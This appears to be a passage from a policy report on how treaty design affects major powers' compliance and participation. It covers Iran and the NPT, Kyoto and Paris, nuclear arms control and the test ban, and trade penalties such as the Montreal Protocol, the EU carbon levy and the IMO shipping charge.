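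On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined, bombing nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that a ceasefire has not fully ended.

Inspectors visited the nuclear power station at Bushehr in September 2026 but have had no access to Iran's other nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA therefore cannot say where the 440 kg is. That month its board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

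Iranian politicians have threatened several times to leave the NPT:

- In spring 2026 members of parliament introduced an urgent bill to withdraw. Their spokesman on security, Ebrahim Rezaei, said the treaty "has brought us no benefit", as quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*.
- In September they pushed to speed up a withdrawal bill, many of them arguing that staying in would "bring nothing but losses" (John (2026), in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). By October, Rezaei was counting ten such proposals.
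- On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss leaving, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

Iran has not given notice of withdrawal under Article X, so it is still a party to the treaty, though the IAEA's board has found it in breach and it keeps inspectors out of nearly all its sites. On 5 December 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was still a member and had not changed its nuclear doctrine. Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate* (2026) adds that the government is not considering withdrawal.

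Araghchi was less clear about the religious ruling against nuclear weapons issued by Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who died in the war. Infobae reports him saying that the ban still stands, but in The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026), he says it "belonged to the late supreme leader" and that Iran now has a new leader.

If Iran left the treaty, it would have a better case than North Korea had in 2003, since the bombing of its nuclear sites is plainly an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject. But leaving would not free it to enrich uranium. An IAEA (2026) board document cites a 2006 Security Council resolution that orders Iran to suspend all enrichment. European governments restored that resolution in September 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 deal, though Iran, Russia and China say the move was invalid.

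### Does the contrast reward leaving early?

North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran, which stayed in and has not built any, has been bombed twice. The political scientist Robert Kelly concludes that the lesson for hostile small states is to "sprint for nukes as North Korea did" or face air strikes (Kelly (2025), in *My latest for Foreign Policy*). Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) notes that Iraq and Libya gave up weapons programmes and later came under attack, and that Iran was attacked twice during negotiations.

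However, nuclear weapons cannot explain why North Korea survived the years before it had a usable one. More than 13 years passed between its first exit notice and its first test. For most of that time, it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most. The United States seriously considered bombing it during those years. North Korea's artillery could have devastated Seoul, which is close to the border. Iran had missiles and allied militias, but they did not deter Israel.

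38 North argues that political will was the decisive difference, because Israel was ready to accept the consequences of a war and South Korea was not. Kim Young-sam did later tell an American diplomat that a strike would have left everyone better off. But almost all of South Korea is within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles, so its leaders also faced much greater potential losses than Israel's. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a government's resolve from that of the losses it expects.

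Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, also stresses Seoul's position and adds that North Korea got its plutonium before anyone could detect it. This is true only of the first small amount. Most of the plutonium for its early weapons came from the 8,000 rods that had been under IAEA seals for eight years. Perkovich thinks the clearer lesson is that an enemy of the United States or Israel that seeks a bomb will face sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing. After the 2025 strikes, RAND argued that they might deter other states for the same reason. In Iran itself, the attacks have so far made open support for a bomb more common.

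Leaving the treaty would also be dangerous for Iran now. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues in an article summarised by Tabnak, an Iranian news site, that an exit followed by a decision to build weapons could provoke an attack before Iran had a working deterrent. Article X requires a state to give three months' notice of its exit, which would undermine any attempt to build a bomb quickly and in secret. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that threatening to leave is more useful to Iran, as leverage, than leaving would be.

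North Korea's history does not really support leaving early either. It separated its first plutonium and bought its first centrifuges while it was a party to the treaty, and the withdrawal notice it gave and then suspended in 1993 helped it win a deal that kept it safe for eight years. It left only when it had enough fuel rods for several bombs within reach. If other governments copy it, they will stay in the treaty for as long as membership gives them cover. Iran already has some of that cover, since it can keep inspectors away from its uranium and still say it has not left.

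The replies are weaker against Araghchi's narrower complaint that membership "did not protect our programme". The nuclear powers have separately pledged not to use nuclear weapons against most of the NPT's non-nuclear parties, but the treaty itself never promised protection from conventional attack, even for sites under IAEA inspection. A government that fears such an attack has less reason to stay in the treaty, or to let inspectors map its facilities, than it had before June 2025.

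## Choosing between binding and non-binding commitments

A treaty legally binds a major power as much as any other party, but international courts and the Security Council can rarely enforce it against such a state. If legal force affects what a major power does, it must do so mainly through the state's own courts, legislature and officials, or through other governments' willingness to trust its future promises.

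Whether a treaty's commitments are binding matters less directly to a state outside it. But binding commitments may be the reason the state stayed out, as the US Senate's resistance to binding emissions targets shows.

### The case for each form

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out the main arguments in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They treat law as a matter of degree. An agreement is "harder" if it creates legal obligations, states them precisely and lets a third party, such as a court, interpret them.

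In their account, hard law makes promises more credible. When a government wins a domestic vote before ratifying a treaty, it shows that its promise has support beyond the current leader. The treaty may then become domestic law, which gives courts and officials grounds to resist if the government later changes its mind. Breaking the treaty also harms a state's reputation more than breaking a non-binding commitment would, because other governments may doubt its other legal promises.

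Some of this applies poorly to the United States, where the Senate vote makes it hard to join a treaty but not to leave one.

Governments can agree on soft law more quickly than on a binding treaty, and revise it more easily. Abbott and Snidal recommend it when governments are unsure how a problem will develop or don't want to give up much control. It can also attract states that would refuse a binding treaty.

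In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala objects to the idea of soft law, arguing that an agreement is either binding (a "contract") or not (a "pledge"). He also argues that legal form is separate from how much an agreement requires of states and how well it is monitored. The three trade off, because a government that expects to be held legally to every word will promise less or insist on weak monitoring. Requiring a binding text can therefore produce a shallower agreement.

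The North Sea is the usual example of a non-binding commitment achieving more than binding ones. Binding conventions had done little to reduce pollution there by 1987, when ministers pledged, without legal force, to roughly halve the nutrients and toxic substances reaching the sea by 1995. Most of the countries met the goal for phosphorus, though not for nitrogen. The sea's condition had become a political issue by the time of the pledge, so the ministers might have accepted a stricter treaty too.

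### How much to ask and how many join

Drafters face a related trade-off between how much a treaty requires and how many states join. Suppose ten countries have equal emissions. The least willing would cut its emissions by at most 1%, the next by at most 2%, and so on up to 10%. A country stays out and cuts nothing if the treaty requires more than its limit.

| What the treaty asks of each party | Countries that join | Average cut across all ten |
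|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 3% | 8 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 6 | 3.0% |
| 8% | 3 | 2.4% |
| Each country sets its own target | 10 | Up to 5.5% |

Self-set targets look best here because they get something from the least willing countries without holding back the most willing. But the 5.5% average holds only if every country promises as much as it is willing to do and then does it. If countries did only half of that, the average would be 2.75%, and a uniform 5% treaty would do better.

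The example also fixes each country's limit in advance. A government may be willing to do more if it trusts its rivals to do the same, and creating that trust is the main purpose of a binding treaty. If the least willing country is also the largest emitter, losing it would weaken the treaty far more than the table shows.

### Kyoto's binding targets and the Paris pledges

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell emissions credits in the meantime. However, binding penalties required an amendment to the protocol, and the parties never adopted one.

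Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 with a target of 6% below 1990 levels, but by 2011 its emissions were roughly 18% above them. Opposition parties had passed a law in 2007 that required the government to meet the target, but a federal court ruled the next year that judges could not enforce the law. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave, saying it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on credits.

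Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the target period ended, so Canada avoided a formal finding that it had missed its target. This suggests that the government cared somewhat about being in breach. But the penalty applied only if Canada stayed in, and leaving required only a year's written notice.

Canada also missed its non-binding 2010 pledge to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020. Emissions fell only about 10%, even with the pandemic. Kyoto's binding target had not made Canada comply either, and it gave the government a reason to withdraw.

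Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits. Much of this was easy, because emissions in Russia and other former communist countries had collapsed in the 1990s, before the targets applied.

Estimates of Kyoto's effect must account for the selection effect. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto targets. Governments that favour international law tend to join both, but joining the court should not itself affect emissions. They estimated that a binding target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making the goods it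 imports. Production had apparently moved abroad.

Their method fails if governments that favour the court also tend to favour climate policy, which is quite possible. Nada Maamoun used a different method in 2019 and also found a reduction of about 7%. But Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found very little evidence of any effect when they compared major emitters with weighted combinations of countries without targets whose emissions had followed similar paths before Kyoto.

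Support for binding targets then shrank. Japan and Russia refused new targets for 2013–2020. The amendment that set targets for those years entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

The Paris Agreement brought in the United States and China, neither of which had accepted a binding limit under Kyoto. The first American pledge under Paris was also nominally deeper than the Kyoto target Clinton had signed up to, at roughly 15% below 1990 levels rather than 7%, although its deadline was 13 years later. But most large parties are missing their own Paris pledges, and the United States has left. Neither binding nor non-binding commitments have made a major emitter cut emissions much more than its government wanted to.

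### Binding nuclear duties

Article VI of the NPT obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to separate cuts. The article sets no deadline or penalty, and no nuclear power is now negotiating reductions.

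The parties to the NPT reviewed the treaty in New York in April and May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft outcome document. The last version no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START or a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

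Even the weaker draft failed, after the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons and Iran refused to accept it. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus. It was the third conference in a row to end without one. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

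The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards that the treaty's legal obligations remain. Other governments can base complaints on those obligations, but their complaints have not produced a timetable in 56 years.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, worked better for most of its life. It took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, a limit both met by the 2018 deadline. They carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which the treaty did not allow, but said Russia would keep to the limits. The binding duty to accept inspections failed before the limits did. Each government knew that if it added warheads, the other could too, which gave both a reason to hold back that did not depend on the law.

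New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to keep the limits for another year and says Washington never replied, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source saying the two governments were not discussing the subject. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether either side has exceeded the old limits.

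The nearest thing to a replacement for New START is a declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It promises a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets no date for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Unlike New START, it includes China, but it does not limit any country's weapons.

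Non-binding texts can still help bring about a treaty. Potter describes research by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, who found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960. They attribute the decline partly to a 1961 UN resolution, proposed by Ireland and passed unanimously, that called for an agreement against the spread of these weapons. The NPT followed seven years later. But dozens of poor countries that could not have built a bomb became independent in those years, which would have lowered the share even if attitudes had not changed.

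### The halt in nuclear testing

The strongest example of restraint without a treaty in force is the halt in nuclear tests. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have declared a test since then.

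The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Older treaties ban tests in the atmosphere but only limit the size of American and Russian underground tests.

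The halt in nuclear testing is not entirely voluntary in law, because states that sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) take on a duty not to defeat its purpose, though they can easily end that duty. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers said that any test explosion would defeat that purpose (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026).

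The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stopped testing before the treaty existed, so it cannot be the reason they stopped. It may have mattered more to China, which had carried out 45 tests to the United States' more than 1,000 and so had more to learn from further testing. Not testing is mostly in the United States' own interest. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) said other countries would follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. The promise not to test therefore requires little of the United States that it would not do anyway, and is much easier to keep than Article VI.

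Part of the treaty's verification system already works. Its monitoring network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 and can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation set up to run it. The network detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025). Russia still runs its 32 facilities and sends their data despite revoking its ratification, Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026. About 250 experts, including Russians, were practising on-site inspections in Namibia at the time.

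Real inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, and a current dispute shows why they matter. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that American officials put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that China denies the accusation.

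The CTBTO's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for it to identify their cause. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the NPT, cites the related argument that some states have tested or considered testing because nobody can enforce the test ban yet.

### The American testing order

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that it is the Department of Energy that tests warheads, and that it already does so in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean missile tests.

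The government has still not settled what it means. In March 2026 DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said in September that the administration had taken no active steps to resume explosive testing that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring it (Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026)).

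American officials have meanwhile worked on detecting secret nuclear tests by other countries. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that they set off a large conventional explosive in a cavity about 300 metres under the Nevada desert. A cavity muffles the seismic waves from a blast, and the United States suspects China of hiding tests this way, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The United States is also seeking visits to Chinese nuclear sites in return for visits to its own, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

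Russia says it still observes its own moratorium on nuclear testing. But Putin has warned that Russia would answer a full American test with one of its own, and his government has told officials to get the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya ready in case it is needed, Kommersant reports.

The testing halt has therefore continued for 13 months since an American order that may have been meant to end it. This is weaker evidence of a strong norm than it seems, because US officials have estimated that preparing a fully instrumented underground test would take two to three years.

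### A binding health duty and a voluntary code

WHO's members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers in 2010. It asks rich countries not to recruit actively from countries with severe shortages of doctors and nurses. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016) asked people who worked on recruitment in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States what had changed after four years.

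Most respondents knew of no significant policy change caused by the code, and 41% were largely unaware of it. Only 44 of the 393 people contacted replied. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, which would make real awareness even lower. The survey measured impressions rather than recruitment itself, but other data are consistent with its results. By 2013 the number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa and working in the United States was growing by 5.4% a year.

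Tam and colleagues contrast this with a British code from 2001 that penalized recruitment agencies for breaking it. They could lose the right to supply staff to the National Health Service, the country's largest employer. Foreign-trained doctors fell from 74.7% of new doctors in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007. The code may not have been the main cause, since Britain was also training more doctors and tightened its immigration rules for foreign doctors in 2006.

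The British code was a domestic rule, so the comparison is better evidence about penalties than about international legal form. The International Health Regulations are binding, yet many governments broke their reporting rules in early 2020. A binding duty without penalties did not clearly work better than a voluntary one when compliance was inconvenient.

### The record by regime

In these cases, a major power's conduct depended less on whether a promise was legally binding than on how much of a burden it imposed and whether anyone could retaliate in kind for a breach. Hoffman and colleagues found that only enforcement mechanisms were linked to better results, which is consistent with this. But governments chose the form of each agreement with its contents in mind, so the table cannot show what the same promise would have achieved in the other form.

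| Regime | Legal form | Enforcement | Major powers as parties | Major powers as non-parties | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Binding targets for rich countries | Shortfall plus 30%, though not legally binding | EU and Japan met their first targets; Russia's required no effort; China had none | US emissions stayed above the target it had signed | Governments kept the targets they could afford |
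| Paris Agreement | Binding procedures, self-set targets | None | Most are missing their pledges | US dropped its pledge and stopped reporting | Domestic politics and energy prices |
| NPT, Article VI | Binding duty to negotiate, no deadline | None | Large US and Russian cuts after the Cold War; no talks now | China and France built up their arsenals before joining in 1992 | Rivalry between the nuclear powers |
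| New START | Binding caps until February 2026 | None, but each side could respond in kind | Both kept the caps; Russia stopped inspections | China was never covered and is expanding its arsenal | Each side feared a build-up by the other |
| Nuclear test ban | Treaty not in force; national moratoria | None, though monitoring works | No parties bound yet | No confirmed test by the five since 1996; US accuses Russia and China | Testing would help rivals catch up |
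| International Health Regulations | Binding | None | China reported late in 2020; the US and others restricted travel | Too early to judge the US | Honest reporting can be costly |
| WHO recruitment code | Voluntary | None | No parties, since it is not a treaty; little change found in the US or Britain | Does not apply | Shortages of staff at home |

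## Choosing provisions that raise the cost of staying out or leaving

Canada avoided Kyoto's penalty by leaving the treaty. A state can escape any penalty that applies only to parties by leaving or never joining, and a heavier penalty gives a reluctant state more reason to do so. The economist Scott Barrett (1998) argued that the main limit on international cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free riders, states that benefit from a treaty without contributing to it. Some treaties therefore put states that stay out at a disadvantage, and a few do the same to states that leave.

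### Trade bans and the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the current rules on trade with non-parties:

- Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993.
- They also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and, unless they objected to the list, ban imports of those products from non-parties.
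- They had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Experts later decided that this was impracticable.
- They must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies or credit for such exports.

A state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so a party cannot keep its trade while ignoring later amendments. But the parties can exempt a non-party that follows the rules and reports its data. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* records that they exempted Colombia in 1992, before it joined. The article therefore penalises states more for how they act than for not joining. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, phased out CFCs on the protocol's schedule anyway, largely to protect its exports.

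Every UN member has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives much of the credit to its restrictions on trade with non-members. He says the parties never had to impose them because the threat was enough. Other governments believed the threat because carrying it out would have helped the parties by stopping CFC production from moving to countries without controls. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more states joined, the market left to the others shrank until staying out made little sense.

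In *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, the trade researcher Duncan Brack found that the negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade restrictions were mainly meant to attract members or to keep industry from moving. He concludes that the restrictions contributed significantly to both membership and the protection of the ozone layer.

Money mattered too, since China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of complying. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund for these payments had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The problem was also unusually easy to solve, because substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell them. Above all, the United States wanted the treaty, so the trade bans never had to work against a superpower determined to stay out.

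The Basel Convention bans trade in hazardous waste between parties and non-parties. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) gives two reasons for all rules of this kind: to encourage states to join and to stop free riding. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. It still trades waste with parties, because the convention lets them make separate agreements with non-parties if those agreements protect the environment equally well. An exception like this makes a ban easier to accept, but it can also remove most of the pressure to join.

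### Denied supplies

After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export licences, and the group changes them by consensus.

At first the group required safeguards only on the items its members sold, so a buyer could run an imported reactor under inspection and make bomb material in a plant it had built itself. The 1992 rule closed this gap by requiring safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear facilities. The rule probably explains only a small part of why Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, because both had already ended military rule, stopped their weapons work and opened their nuclear sites to each other's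 inspectors.

Denying goods to a state works less well if the state can learn to make them. When Canada stopped helping India after the 1974 nuclear test, Indian engineers finished the reactor Canada had left half-built and went on to build more of the same type. Denial also lasts only as long as the suppliers agree to it, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008.

The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits what parties may supply to non-parties. It sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Parties may never send non-parties anything on the first list, which includes nerve agents. Since April 2000 they have not been allowed to trade chemicals on the second list with non-parties either. To supply non-parties with chemicals on the third list, which covers common industrial chemicals, they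 need a certificate from the buyer's government saying what the chemicals are for.

These limits helped bring the United States into the treaty. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that the industry could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, although opponents of the treaty thought that figure far too high. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. President Clinton and many senators from both parties already wanted it, so the sales limits probably did more to help supporters win a close debate than to change the government's position. The limits have not persuaded Israel, Egypt or North Korea to join.

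Treaties can reward members as well as deny benefits to states outside them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy, and that the chemical weapons treaty's inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry.

A supply rule needs fewer members than a trade ban. It can work with a few countries if they include every important supplier, but one supplier that keeps selling can defeat it.

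### Border charges

The EU's carbon border levy makes importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity pay for the carbon dioxide released in producing these goods. The price follows what European factories pay for emissions permits. The levy has applied since January 2026 and will rise until 2034, as the EU phases out free permits for its own factories. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027.

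Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the exporting country, whether or not that country belongs to the Paris Agreement. The exporting country's government can therefore keep the revenue by setting its own carbon price, which gives it a reason to do so even if it isn't concerned about the climate.

Several governments responded to the levy before anyone had paid it. Turkey, which sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, signed the Paris Agreement in 2016 but did not ratify it until October 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the levy. It passed a law in July 2025 to set up a carbon market. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and Britain agreed to work towards linking its market with the EU's, which would exempt British exporters from the levy. The levy was only one of the reasons for these changes, since Turkey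 was also promised more than $3 billion in climate finance and China had planned its extension for years.

Other countries have resisted the levy. Russia brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, and India has objected repeatedly. In August 2025, as part of a trade deal with the United States, the EU said it would work on making the levy more flexible. So far, the levy has influenced countries that depend on the European market much more than it has influenced a large economy with its own bargaining power.

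This kind of charge also has technical limits. Barrett points out that two identical steel beams from the same country can have very different emissions, depending on where the electricity came from. An exporter can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers its bill without lowering its emissions. The charge makes imports compete on fairer terms, but it doesn't make an outsider pay for the rest of its emissions.

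### A participation game

A simple game shows why the number of members matters so much. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 195 states and that joining a treaty costs each of them 10. Each state gains 1 from its own effort, so joining has a net cost of 9. It gains from other states' efforts whether it joins or not, so those gains do not affect its choice.

Every member restricts trade with non-members, and a non-member loses 0.15 from each member's restriction. A state does better by joining once its total loss from staying out exceeds 9, which happens when there are more than 60 members. A large economy that relies less on trade might lose only 0.05 per member, so it would join only when there are more than 180.

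No state wants to join until membership passes the threshold, after which every state does, so the same treaty could end up with no members or with all of them. If the large economy lost less than about 0.046 per member, it would stay out even if every other state had joined.

Now suppose that non-members retaliate by restricting trade with members. A state that joins then pays the net cost of 9 and also loses trade with everyone still outside. With *k* members among the other 194 states, it joins if:

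0.15 × *k* > 9 + 0.15 × (194 − *k*)

This gives a threshold of 127.

| State | Members needed without retaliation | Members needed with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.15 per restriction | More than 60 | More than 127 |
| Loses 0.05 per restriction | More than 180 | More than 187 |

The method comes from *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), which shows that with retaliation the threshold is always more than half of the other states. A government that has no idea what the others will do, and so treats each as equally likely to join or not, will therefore find it safer to stay out.

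A complete trade ban hurts members even if nobody retaliates, because they lose the trade too. A 2016 model by Barrett, summarised in Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), includes this loss, so the higher thresholds are the better guide for a ban. The Montreal Protocol limited the loss by banning trade only in certain chemicals and products.

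Now suppose that 185 smaller economies each lose 0.15 per restriction and ten large ones each lose 0.05. Without retaliation, once 61 of the smaller economies have joined, the other smaller ones follow, and together the 185 are enough to bring in the large ones. With retaliation, each large economy may still be better off outside even if all 185 smaller ones join. At least three large economies would have to join together before the others followed. In reality, losing trade with a large economy hurts far more than losing trade with a small one, so a treaty that several large economies reject would be harder to sustain than in this example.

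Drafters can reduce the risk by having the treaty enter into force only once enough states have ratified it to pass the threshold. A government can then ratify early without taking on the treaty's obligations before enough others have joined.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea on students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for small sums of money. In some groups, one player's vote was enough to link trade to cooperation. In others, linking needed as many votes as the threshold, and those who voted for it had to cooperate for the next five rounds. When the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups under the first rule tried linking, but fewer than half made it work. Under the second rule, three-quarters tried it, and those groups succeeded. The experiment is weak evidence about how governments would behave, but it shows that players can recognise the threshold and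 use it.

The penalty must also apply to parties that break the treaty. Otherwise, as Barrett notes, a state could join to escape the trade restrictions and then do nothing.

The threat of retaliation can sometimes change a superpower's policy. The United States put tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, with a presidential election less than a year away. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. But the EU had two advantages that states trying to bring a superpower into a new treaty lack: it was acting as one large market, and it was acting under rules that the United States had accepted and did not want to lose.

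### The shipping charge as a test

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, nearly adopted the first worldwide charge on greenhouse gases in 2025. Its Net-Zero Framework would make large ships pay $100 or $380 per tonne of emissions above set limits, depending on how far they exceeded the limits. In April 2025 members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions.

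The framework would become part of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which constrains non-parties unusually well. A ship that breaks MARPOL's rules loses its safety certificate, and its owner then cannot get insurance or bank loans, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. A government that disliked the charge would therefore gain little by staying out, which gave it a strong reason to stop other governments from adopting it.

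The United States tried to block the Net-Zero Framework for international shipping. It walked out of the April talks and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. In August, four cabinet members declared that the country would not accept any environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). Just before the October vote on adoption, the government listed possible penalties for countries that supported the framework, including port fees, visa restrictions on their sailors and sanctions on their officials.

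On 17 October, members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. China, India and Kenya had backed the draft in April but voted for the delay, and Greece and Cyprus abstained.

In the game, if one powerful state makes threats like these and each member stands to lose 5, the net cost of joining rises from 9 to 14 and the threshold from 60 members to 93, even if no other state retaliates. The United States also made its threats before the framework existed, when supporters had no trade restrictions of their own to respond with.

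The threats were probably not the only reason countries changed their votes. Researchers at University College London (UCL) first treated the changes as evidence that American pressure had worked (*Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, India Shipping News). They later called US and Saudi pressure central but said the full causes were hard to separate (*Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, India Shipping News). Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they feared higher import prices and did not know how members would share the money raised. The UCL group had estimated that the framework would raise transport costs by around 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035.

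The framework has since regained some support, although the United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to drop it entirely (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). At the spring meeting, 59 countries backed it as the basis for further work, while 51 wanted to reopen it. Five countries returned to supporting it, and ten that had abstained now backed it (Ship & Bunker, *MEPC 84*). By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of members favoured a central system of charges (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, 2026).

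Five more days of talks in November failed to settle the remaining disputes, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the IMO postponed the decision again, until 2027. The rules could enter into force in 2029 if members adopt them then, two years later than first planned (WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026)).

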